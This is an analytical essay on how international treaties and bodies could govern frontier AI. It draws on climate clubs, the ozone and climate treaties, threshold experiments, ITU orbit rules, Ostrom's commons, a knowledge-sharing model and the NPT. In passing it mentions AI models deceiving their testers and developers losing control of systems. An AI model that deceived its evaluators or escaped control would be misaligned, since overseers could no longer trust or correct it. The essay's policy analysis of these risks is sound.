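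Nordhaus proposed a treaty that includes a penalty for countries that stay out. Members of his climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from nonmembers. He simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. A 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gain at a carbon price of $25 a ton, and a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of it at $50.

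When the club asked for a carbon price of $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every country in. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price across the world was lower than when the club asked for only $50, because so many countries chose to pay the tariff instead of joining. That kept the club small, and a small club's tariffs do less damage to the countries outside it.

Suppose the other high-income countries have formed a club with a $25 carbon price. Without tariffs, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. If members charge outsiders a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of the change comes from the tariffs the United States itself would collect from the remaining outsiders, which are worth $36.7 billion to it.

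The simulations show that modest penalties could be enough, but this result depends on two generous assumptions. Countries must profit from imposing small tariffs, and nobody can retaliate, which Nordhaus would secure by amending international trade law. The tariff fights between the United States and China since 2018 make it hard to believe that large economies would accept such penalties without retaliating, and retaliation would hurt the club's members too.

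### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Three treaties can be compared by how many countries joined, how much they required of their members (their depth) and what happened afterwards. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the current climate treaty.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participation | 24 countries in 1987, later every UN member | Limits only for richer countries, without the United States | Nearly every country at the start |
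| Depth | No CFCs in developed countries by 1995, or anywhere by 2010 | Emissions 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 | Each country chooses its own pledge |
| Cost of staying out | Trade bans | None | None |
| What followed | Countries phased out CFCs | Global emissions rose | Global emissions kept rising |

Montreal is the only one of the three with both wide membership and deep obligations. The trade bans partly explain this, but ozone was also an easier problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists affordable substitutes for CFCs, agreement among scientists, and a danger (skin cancer) that the public could understand. The benefits of acting outweighed the costs for most countries, and for some influential ones this was true even if no other country acted. In Barrett's example, this is like reducing the cost of restraint from 3.5 to below 1, at which point every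 country holds back without a treaty.

The Montreal Protocol may still have been needed. According to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance*, governments signed it within two years of the discovery of a sharp ozone loss over Antarctica, even though the affected American industries were worth over $350 billion in today's money. The same article acknowledges some uncertainty about how much the treaty sped up the reductions. Because Montreal had both cheap substitutes and trade bans, we can't tell from its success how well trade bans would work without the substitutes.

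Kyoto had much less effect. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes one group of researchers who called it "a largely ineffective treaty". It set no limits for the developing countries where emissions were growing fastest, and it did not penalize countries for staying out. These are better reasons to doubt its effect than the rise in global emissions, which might have been faster without the treaty.

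Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement because each government could decide what to promise. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett called enforcement the biggest challenge, partly because countries may not want to cut emissions without assurance that others will. India, for example, was planning to double its coal use over the following decade or so, and nothing in the agreement would stop it. The agreement relies on countries reviewing one another's pledges. In an experiment summarised by Barrett (2016), this kind of review led players to set higher group targets and pledge more, but not to contribute more.

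Writing just after the Paris conference, Keohane and Victor (2016) judged that the UN's climate process had had little real impact on emissions over the previous two decades. The effect of the Paris Agreement itself is harder to measure than that of the Montreal Protocol, because solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper after Paris, and governments would have used more of them anyway.

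### When everyone complies

Governments keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time. Some legal scholars, notably Abram and Antonia Chayes, took this as evidence that treaties seldom need punishments. They argued that countries break rules mostly because the rules are vague or because their governments lack the money and staff to follow them, so technical help does more good than sanctions.

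The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that a high compliance rate may only show that governments avoid signing treaties that would be hard to keep. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves countries from what they would have done without it. Countries comply with shallow treaties because they have little to gain by cheating. The deeper the treaty, the more they can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to deter them.

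Russia and Ukraine easily met their emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol because the collapse of Soviet industry had cut their emissions years before the treaty took effect. The treaty therefore changed little of what they did, even though they complied fully.

Shallow treaties can become deeper. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required its members only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Three years later, once substitutes looked practical, they agreed on a complete phase-out. A stricter text might have attracted fewer countries at first. But the protocol included trade bans from the start, so it also fits the view of Downs and colleagues that deep agreements need serious penalties.

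Gilligan argued that treaties don't always have to choose between many members and deep obligations. They face that choice when every member has to do the same thing, because the least willing country then sets the level for all. If obligations can differ, a reluctant country can join on easier terms without weakening the other members' obligations. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave developing countries more time to comply. This approach would be harder to use in an AI agreement if a country could use its easier terms to overtake the others.

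### Groups facing a disaster

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether groups of six students would cooperate more when the alternative was a catastrophe. Each student got €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, each player had a 90% chance of losing everything.

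When the chance of losing everything was 90%, each player would keep €20 if everyone paid €2 a round, compared with an average of €4 if nobody paid. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50%, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did. The failures at 10% are easy to explain, because players who paid nothing could expect to keep €36 rather than €20.

Barrett attributes those failures to the ban on communication and works out what a treaty would have done. Six members would pay €20 each. If one left, the other five would cut their joint payment to €84. The leaver would then have to pay the missing €36 itself or face the likely loss, and would end up with €4 either way. It would have kept €20 by staying, so the threat of disaster keeps every member in the treaty, as trade bans did in the earlier example.

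This works because everyone knows exactly how much is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know, in an experiment with 400 students in Germany. In groups of ten, each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each person in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each person lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. In other versions, a spinning wheel set the loss, the threshold or both after the students had bought their chips.

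| What the students knew | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of €15, threshold of 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss between €10 and €20, threshold of 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss of €15, threshold between 100 and 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when students were uncertain about the threshold, but not when they were uncertain about the size of the loss. With a known threshold of 150, a student whose group has bought 135 chips can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. With an uncertain threshold, no single purchase is decisive. Each chip between the 100th and the 200th lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05. Once the cheap chips are gone, the students face a prisoner's dilemma again, because each chip costs the buyer €1 but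 is worth only €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group.

Under threshold uncertainty, the students proposed higher group targets than before, 166 chips on average, and their pledges added up to about 158, but 82% of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. When the threshold and the loss were both known, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged. Two groups still failed, and in each, one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

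Students playing for a few euros are a poor stand-in for governments, which negotiate for years and can punish each other in other ways. Later experiments have still found much the same pattern. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews them and adds that people cooperate less with an uncertain threshold than with a known one, but more than with no threshold at all. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did worst when players did not even know the odds, but did better if members signalled early that they were willing to pay. Better science may not improve cooperation gradually. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) set out to test the theory that cooperation should succeed when uncertainty is below a certain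 level and fail above it.

### Which case AI resembles

Few countries have to agree on AI, which is one large advantage over climate change. Suppose only five powers could build frontier AI and the payoffs were the same as in the first example. Four would still join and one would stay out, but the five together would get 6 of a possible 7.5, or 80% of the possible gain, compared with 4% for 100 countries.

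The calculation assumes that each country's restraint adds a little to everyone's safety, as each ton of avoided carbon does. But if a single developer can cause a catastrophe, the restraint of the other four may be worth nothing. Suppose, then, that each power gets a benefit of 5 if all five hold back and no benefit otherwise. Each gets a net 1.5 when all hold back and would get 0 after leaving. No country has a reason to free ride, because the agreement would fail without it, so a treaty of all five is self-enforcing.

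The drawback is that each power has to trust all the others. If it judges them independently, it needs to be about 91% sure that each of the other four will hold back before doing the same is worth the loss of 3.5. With 20 capable powers and all else equal, it would need to be 98% sure of each of the rest. An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as the ability to build dangerous AI spreads. The agreement also fails if a power expects a private prize worth more than 1.5 from racing alone, so the argument about first-mover advantage applies again.

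AI resembles the experiments in which students failed to coordinate, because the threshold for disaster is unknown. Nobody knows at what level of capability developers would lose control of a system, and researchers disagree widely even about how likely that is. Governments could agree on an artificial limit, such as a cap on the compute used for training, but going slightly over it would not set off a disaster, so the limit would need penalties that a known natural threshold does not. Fear of catastrophe might get governments to negotiate and announce ambitious goals, but the students also announced ambitious goals and still failed to coordinate.

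Cutting off access to advanced chips is the obvious penalty for countries that stay out. Nordhaus found that taxing only the carbon in imported goods did little to attract members, because most of a country's emissions never cross a border. Advanced chips do cross borders, and most countries can't make their own, so losing access would hurt them. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it can't threaten to withhold those chips as a penalty. It could offer to restore access if China joins, but that would strengthen its main rival. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

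### What middle powers can add

A country without a frontier developer gives up almost nothing by signing a limit on frontier AI. If a hundred such countries signed, the treaty would look broad but restrain nobody, which is the problem Downs and colleagues identified. Middle powers matter more for what they can withhold from countries that stay out than for their signatures.

Some middle powers control steps in chip production that are very hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If their governments joined, a treaty could cut off hardware to even a well-funded new entrant. Middle powers also host much of the AI compute outside the United States and China. If they applied the same rules at home, developers could not avoid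 a limit by moving there, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade bans kept CFC makers from escaping its limits by relocating.

Middle powers may also be easier to recruit. In Nordhaus's climate club simulations with a tariff, Canada joined 88% of the time and the European Union 83%, compared with 70% for the United States and 63% for China. Countries were more likely to join if they traded a lot and could meet the club's terms cheaply. Many middle powers would be in a similar position with AI, since they depend on trade and have little frontier development to slow down. They could promise in advance to apply chip and market restrictions once both the United States and China had joined, which would raise the cost of staying out for everyone else.

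Middle powers have much less influence over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. In Nordhaus's model, the United States loses $10 billion a year if every other region is in the club and charges it a 2% tariff, which is small compared with what its government believes is at stake in AI. Many middle powers also rely on American or Chinese models and cloud services, so they could lose more from a confrontation than the United States or China would. The Netherlands has restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China under American pressure, but it would find it much harder to restrict sales to American chipmakers.

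## Sharing resources and dividing the gains

Countries that all want an agreement can still fail to reach one because they want different terms. An equal ceiling on compute and a freeze at present levels would both slow the AI race, but the ceiling suits China better and the freeze suits the United States better. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that almost every attempt at international cooperation runs into this problem. Governments have to settle on one of many possible agreements before any of them can be tempted to cheat on it.

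He also showed that although a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, as in the repeated games above, it gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms, because the winner enjoys them for longer.

### Holding out for better terms

In the simplest version of Fearon's model, two states can choose between two agreements, and each waits for the other to give in. Suppose the choice is between the freeze and the equal ceiling. Each state gets 7 a year under the agreement it prefers and 3 a year under the other, and loses 5 a year until they agree. Both discount the future at 10% a year, a discount factor of about 0.9.

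A state that holds out for a year ends up 8 worse off, because it loses 5 instead of gaining 3. If its rival gives in, it gains an extra 4 a year forever, which is worth 40 today at a 10% discount rate. If the rival has a 20% chance of giving in each year, the expected gain from waiting equals the loss (0.2 × 40 = 8). With a higher chance, the state would always wait, and with a lower one it would give in at once. In equilibrium, both states therefore give in at a rate of 20% a year, and they reach agreement after 2.5 years on average. If they discount the future at only 5%, the extra gain is worth 80, each state gives in at half the rate, and the average delay doubles to five years.

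The same numbers show why a long future helps with enforcement. Suppose a state that cheats gets 20 a year until the other side discovers the violation, and cooperation then ends for good. The detection lag is the time between the violation and its discovery. The last column below gives the longest detection lag at which the state with the worse terms still prefers to comply.

| Discount rate | Value today of the better terms | Average delay before agreement | Longest detection lag |
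| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20 | 1.25 years | 1.9 years |
| 10% | 40 | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 5% | 80 | 5 years | 7.7 years |
| 2% | 200 | 12.5 years | 19.3 years |

A lopsided agreement is harder to keep because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. If each state got 5 a year instead, the agreement would hold with a lag of up to 5.1 years, rather than 3.9, at a 10% discount rate.

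These delays are the worst case, because the model also has equilibria in which one side gives in immediately. Real negotiators can usually compromise too, and models that allow any compromise typically predict immediate agreement when both sides know each other's payoffs. Delay can still occur when neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, because each may hold out to show that it can manage without one. In Fearon's version with private information, the state that loses less from having no agreement holds out longer and gets its way.

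Case studies support the idea that agreeing on terms causes more trouble than cheating does. Fearon cites research on the 1978 Bonn economic summit that found little sign that fear of broken promises hindered the talks. But he warns that this evidence is biased, because governments rarely negotiate seriously when they expect an agreement to be unenforceable. The cases in which fear of cheating matters most may therefore never be negotiated.

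States also settle sooner in his model if the gains from cooperation will be short-lived. Governments that expect AGI soon would then have less reason to haggle, but also less reason to keep any agreement they signed.

### Frequencies and orbits

Radio illustrates this problem well because nearly everyone wants some agreement. Two transmitters on the same frequency can spoil each other's signals, so even a weak country can do damage if it is left out. *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, argues that disputes in this field are about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that power decides the choice. States created no common rules where one side could get what it wanted alone, as in satellite photography of other countries. They did create rules for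 the radio spectrum, where no state could settle matters alone, and changed them as the balance of power shifted.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, administers those rules. Every few years its members revise a treaty that sets aside bands of frequencies for uses such as broadcasting or satellites. A company that wants to operate satellites files its plans with the ITU through a government. Later applicants must avoid interfering with earlier ones, so there is an advantage to filing first.

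Countries without a space industry have long objected to this. The dispute began over the geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same spot on Earth. In the 1976 Bogotá Declaration, eight equatorial states claimed sovereignty over the parts of the orbit above their territory, but countries with space programmes and others rejected the claim, according to *SPS International Agreements*. Latecomers did get a more limited benefit, because the ITU reserves some geostationary frequencies for countries that may not use them for years, as Altagrove's *The president of Brazil's Anatel telecom regulator on changing ITU rules* explains.

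Companies are now building constellations of thousands of satellites in low Earth orbit, where no country has a reserved share. Brazil's telecoms regulator, Carlos Manuel Baigorri, wants to abolish first-come filing there because countries that can't launch until later may find the orbit full. But he did not explain how reserved shares would work. A satellite in low orbit passes over much of the world, so there is no obvious national slot to set aside.

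In June 2025, ministers from the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes China, called for better rules to ensure equal access to these orbits. That December, China applied to the ITU for about 203,000 satellites. *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) argues that the filing is too large to be a near-term plan. SpaceX's launch rate supports this. The company launched 2,300 satellites in 2025, and at that rate the two largest Chinese constellations, with 193,428 satellites between them, would take 84 years to launch.

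Before China, others had filed for more satellites than they seemed likely to launch. In *Weekly Wrap*, Hill describes a Rwandan filing for 337,320 satellites, none of which has reached orbit, and a 2023 application for 29,998 that SpaceX made through Tonga. Some small countries file on behalf of foreigners. An ITU document records that when the ITU's council discussed the free filing each country gets every year, one councillor complained that developing countries often used theirs to help developed ones.

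In 2019 the ITU's members agreed on deadlines to discourage speculative filings. An operator must launch 10% of a constellation within two years, half within five and all within seven. But Hill points out that these deadlines can start as late as seven years after the filing, so an applicant could tie up spectrum for 14 years. On that schedule, China would not need to have the first 10% in orbit until the end of 2034. That 10% is about 19,300 satellites, twice as many as SpaceX had when Hill wrote.

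The ITU is struggling to keep up with filings. In October 2026 the trade publication Space Intel Report said that more than 4,000 were waiting for review, and the ITU's council has decided to devote more resources to clearing the backlog over two years. The ITU has also become stricter about extensions, refusing one to Australia in July 2026. Meanwhile, the American regulator has approved 7,500 more satellites for SpaceX's Starlink network, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit*.

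ITU members keep agreeing that access to orbits should be fair, but they haven't agreed on who should give anything up. Viasat's *Market Access for Satellite Services in the New Space Age* (2026) quotes a 2023 ITU resolution that urges countries to ensure equitable use of orbits. Viasat competes with Starlink and would gain from limits on it. According to the consultancy Access Partnership, three proposals at one ITU conference for a new resolution on low-orbit satellites led only to added wording in existing resolutions. The ITU's top conference closed in Doha in November 2026, and the list of priorities in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) includes no rule for sharing low orbits.

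This fits Krasner's account, in which the countries able to launch satellites have little reason to change the rules. Reserving shares would also leave spectrum idle when a country cannot yet use it. Letting countries rent out their shares would reduce this waste and give poorer countries an income, but the countries that now get spectrum for only the cost of a filing would have to pay rent.

### From villages to states

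The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles common to the lasting arrangements, some of which work better among states than others.

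| Ostrom's principle | Among states |
| --- | --- |
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Partly survives. States are easy to list, but companies can file through a foreign government. |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Hard to achieve. Reserved shares suit geostationary orbit better than low orbit. |
| Most users can help change the rules | Survives. Every ITU member has a vote. |
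| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Survives where use is visible. Many countries can track satellites. |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Weak. The ITU can refuse an extension but cannot fine a state. |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Weak. States can refuse to go to court. |
| Higher authorities respect the users' right to make rules | Has no equivalent, because states have no authority above them. |
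| Several layers of organisation for large resources | Survives. National regulators license companies under ITU rules. |

The weak points mostly concern enforcement. Ostrom's villagers could shame a neighbour or increase a fine, and they usually had courts in the background. Her main cases were also small, with between 50 and 15,000 users, each within a single country. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), which she wrote with four co-authors, adds that global resources leave less room for trial and error. Villages can learn from another village that ruins its pasture, but there is no other planet whose mistakes we can learn from.

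### What is shared in AI

Chips and computing time are like pasture, because a chip that is training one company's model can't train another's at the same time. Developers currently get them much as satellite operators get orbits, by ordering early and in bulk. Reserving some compute for poorer countries would raise the same problem as reserving spectrum, because a country without developers would leave its share idle or rent it to a foreign company. Latecomers are better off with chips than with orbits, though, since factories make more chips every year and old ones become obsolete.

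Unlike many other resources, safety knowledge doesn't run out with use. If one laboratory learns how to stop a model from deceiving its testers, every other laboratory can use the method. Sharing is difficult, however, because explaining a safety technique may reveal how the system works. The United States shared basic nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but has been more reluctant to share complex safety systems, which scientists can't explain properly without close contact.

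Countries also share exposure to accidents, whether or not they agree to. This gives a leading country a selfish reason to help a rival avoid mistakes, and that reason is part of the bargain in the next model.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked whether a leader could persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing some of its discoveries. In their model, two states accumulate basic AI knowledge until one discovers transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. Nobody knows in advance how much knowledge the breakthrough requires. Research costs money, does not always produce a discovery, and occasionally causes an accident that hurts both states.

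Under the proposed deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both revert to racing. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to make the breakthrough first, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology, and both suffer fewer accidents.

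Whether the deal works depends on the size of the gap. In their main example, Stafford and Trager assume that research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and that one discovery in ten is the breakthrough. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period in total, which the states split equally if both have it. Losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 4 per period.

| Laggard's distance behind, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
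| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | accepts | refuses | race |
| 2 | accepts | accepts | deal |
| 3 or more | refuses | accepts | race |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A laggard that is three or more behind would take the deal, but the leader is then so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries.

Even a laggard with no hope of winning keeps racing in this example, because it wants the ordinary benefits of AI. With a discount factor of 0.95, a discovery that brings it 0.45 per period is worth about 8.6 today. A 40% chance of one is worth 3.4, while a period of research costs the laggard 1.25, including its own expected accidents, so it nets about 2.2 per period from racing. Under the deal, it would receive a discovery in 36% of periods, since the leader keeps the breakthrough itself, and this is worth about 3.1. The leader values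 an exclusive discovery for the same reason, since withholding one lets it keep the extra 0.45 per period for itself.

Stafford and Trager describe a "Goldilocks effect", in which the gap between leader and laggard prevents a race only if it is neither too small nor too large. The effect appears when ordinary advances are fairly valuable and the final prize is large. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard far enough behind drops out on its own, so a larger gap is safer. If ordinary advances are worth too much, no gap prevents a race.

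Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When the cost of losing falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the laggard accepts the deal at any distance, but the leader always refuses because it no longer fears the race enough. This complicates Aschenbrenner's argument that a bigger prize makes restraint hopeless, because a bigger prize makes the leader more willing to accept a deal even as it makes the laggard keener to race.

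Paying the laggard would be simpler than sharing knowledge, but it can fail where sharing works. A laggard that takes money and does no research eventually falls too far behind to be a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing while it still can. The leader foresees that too, so the deal can collapse before it begins. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to retaliate. Letting the laggard use the leader's models over the internet, without learning how they work, would probably have the same weakness as money.

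The deal can survive even if the two sides can't observe each other perfectly. Stafford and Trager found cases in which it holds although the laggard could do research in secret, because secret research still costs money and an accident would expose it. They also found that it can hold when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, provided that the leader hands something over on a fixed schedule.

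The model is harder to apply than its table makes it look. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, but nobody has a unit for counting discoveries, so that lag can't be converted into a gap of one, two or three discoveries. The paper suggests that the leader could instead release all its research up to a certain date. The laggard must also accept that its rival will make the breakthrough first, and it is hard to imagine China agreeing to that. The model also assumes that shared knowledge is safe for the laggard to use, and it treats the breakthrough as a prize for the winner, with no risk that the winner loses control of it.

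### The nuclear precedent

The main historical parallel for this model is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

The United States and the Soviet Union originally planned only to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, and they had agreed on this by the end of 1966. Countries without the bomb objected that such a ban would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. Several of them could have built a bomb within a few years, so the superpowers needed their signatures and began revising the text in the second half of 1967. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty now commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager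 see this as an example of their Goldilocks effect, because some countries were close enough to the bomb to demand concessions, but most were not so close that they refused to give it up.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The bargain's role in this is disputed. American security guarantees gave many allies another reason not to build a bomb, and countries that joined the NPT may have already been less interested in weapons. Stafford and Trager also discuss a historian who doubts that there was a bargain at all, since the United States was not committed to helping members when it joined and shared technology with some countries outside the treaty.

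*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a lively debate about whether the whole arrangement for sharing civilian nuclear help has been counterproductive. Some studies find that countries that received this help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of the same studies finds that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require countries to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving help, and the prospect of that help persuaded some to join the NPT.

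An AI version would face a harder technical problem. A power reactor is visibly different from a bomb, and its usual fuel is not enriched enough to make one. But the same AI model may be able to write a company's software and find weaknesses in a rival's power grid, so a leader in AI could struggle to share the peaceful technology without the dangerous one.

### Offers and demands on AI

The United States and China both offer other countries access to AI, but neither generally requires restraint in return. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. Three days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and said China would share its experience and products, particularly with developing countries. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models,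 which anyone can download and keep.

These offers are mostly a contest for customers and influence. The United States does attach conditions to advanced chips through export controls, but it does so to keep the chips from China and other rivals rather than to reward countries for slowing down. The nuclear suppliers could insist on restraint because both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If either the United States or China withheld AI from a country until it accepted safety limits, the other could supply it instead.

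Developing countries are asking for computing power, training and a say in the rules. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by China and co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, that called for helping developing countries build AI capacity. Members at the ITU's Doha conference also agreed to help them build the skills and capacity to benefit from AI, according to IT-Online. Training costs less to provide than chips, but it does little for a country without computers to use the skills on.

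MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does combine access with restraint. The proposal, from a research institute that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development while everyone keeps access to current, safe applications. This access should make the halt easier to accept, but it gives members little reason to stay, because a country that leaves keeps any model it has already downloaded. In Stafford and Trager's deal, a member that leaves gives up all future discoveries. A halt could create a similar incentive by giving members new medical or scientific tools every year, if developers can build them without advancing the capabilities the halt is meant to stop.

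Most developing countries are in a weaker bargaining position than the states that won Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers wanted the states closest to building a bomb to give up that option, but a country without a frontier developer has no AI programme to trade away. It can offer customers, electricity and sites for data centres, and it has a vote at the UN.

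## How international bodies reach decisions

A country's influence varies between international bodies, and governments rarely give a body both equal votes and the power to make binding decisions. In the UN General Assembly, Saint Kitts and Nevis has one vote, the same as the United States, but most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member has to apply, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them.

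### What a body adds to an agreement

Two rivals can keep an agreement going by watching each other, but an agreement among dozens of parties needs someone to call meetings, collect reports and settle arguments about what the text means. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone meet every year, so they don't need to organise a new conference whenever the science changes. Expert panels assess the ozone layer and the substitute chemicals at least every four years. A secretariat collects each country's annual figures, and a committee of ten countries reviews possible failures to comply, so a violation that one government only suspected can become common knowledge.

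On AI, governments most obviously lack shared facts. In RAND's model, one government's low estimate of the danger was enough to make both sides race. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, could narrow such differences. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, argues that such a panel needs political acceptance as well as scientific independence. Political acceptance is already a problem for the new panel. The General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

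### Who can block a decision

| Rule | Who can block a decision | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | Any member | Conference on Disarmament |
| Majority with opt-out | No single member, but objectors can exempt themselves | International Whaling Commission |
| Weighted voting | Any group with enough votes | International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
| Veto | Certain named members | UN Security Council |

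Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member objects. Everyone who has to carry out the decision has accepted it, but acceptance gets harder to obtain as a body grows. If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, all members would accept it 77% of the time in a body of five, but less than 4% of the time in a body of 65. In practice, negotiators improve these odds by trading favours and rewriting the draft until the objections stop. This usually weakens the draft, which is why Chatham House thinks UN talks on AI could end at the lowest common denominator.

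A majority vote with an opt-out is faster than consensus. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling. Norway formally objected, which exempted it from the ban, and it still hunts whales commercially. An opt-out would do more damage to a limit on frontier AI, because the countries most likely to use it are the ones whose restraint matters most.

Weighted voting gives more say to those with more at stake. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the IMF, whose biggest decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. If an AI body allocated votes by compute, Epoch AI's estimates would give the United States 72%, China 10% and everyone else 18%. With a two-thirds threshold, the United States could pass any decision alone. With the IMF's 85% threshold, it could block any decision alone, but China could not. China would be very unlikely to join on those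 terms. If each country had one vote, the United States and China would together have two votes out of 193, and neither would let the other 191 countries control its AI industry.

Any rule that both the United States and China would accept probably gives each of them a veto. That makes it easier for them to join, as the Security Council veto did for the great powers in 1945. But the body could then act on frontier AI only where the two had already agreed.

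### Tightening a treaty without a new one

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the limit or deadline for a chemical already on its list by adopting an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification. This is faster than adding a chemical, which requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. Adopting an adjustment still takes more than an ordinary majority vote.

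A government that wants an adjustment sends its proposal to the secretariat, which circulates it at least six months before the meeting. Delegates try to reach consensus. If they can't, two thirds of the countries voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties.

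The original 1987 rule was closer to voting by compute, because the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. This favoured rich countries. The parties agreed to replace the rule in 1990, when they needed large developing countries such as China and India to join.

They also adopted an adjustment and an amendment on the same day at that London meeting, and again in Copenhagen two years later. The same governments took part each time, so the difference in speed comes mostly from ratification.

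| Meeting | Adjustment took effect after | Amendment took effect after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |

The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus. The option of a vote probably still matters, because a country that objects alone knows it would lose. It would then have to either comply or leave the treaty and face the trade bans.

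Governments could adjust a cap on training compute in the same way, since it is also a number. But it would be hard to get them to sign, because each would be agreeing to future limits it hasn't seen. The Montreal Protocol's members accepted this because they knew which chemicals were covered and expected the limits only to get tighter. There is no such agreement on AI, and a government that wants looser limits next year has little reason to let others vote on them.

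### The price of unanimity

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and decides everything by consensus, including its programme of work. It spent two and a half years negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and in August 1996 India blocked the text. Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, so each of them can block it, and some, including the United States, China and India, have never ratified it.

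The Conference on Disarmament hasn't produced a treaty since 1996. In 2009 it agreed to start talks on banning the production of material for nuclear bombs, but Pakistan blocked them. The Conference's consensus rule only partly explains this failure. Pakistan feared that a ban would preserve India's larger stockpile, so a majority vote would probably have produced a treaty that Pakistan didn't sign.

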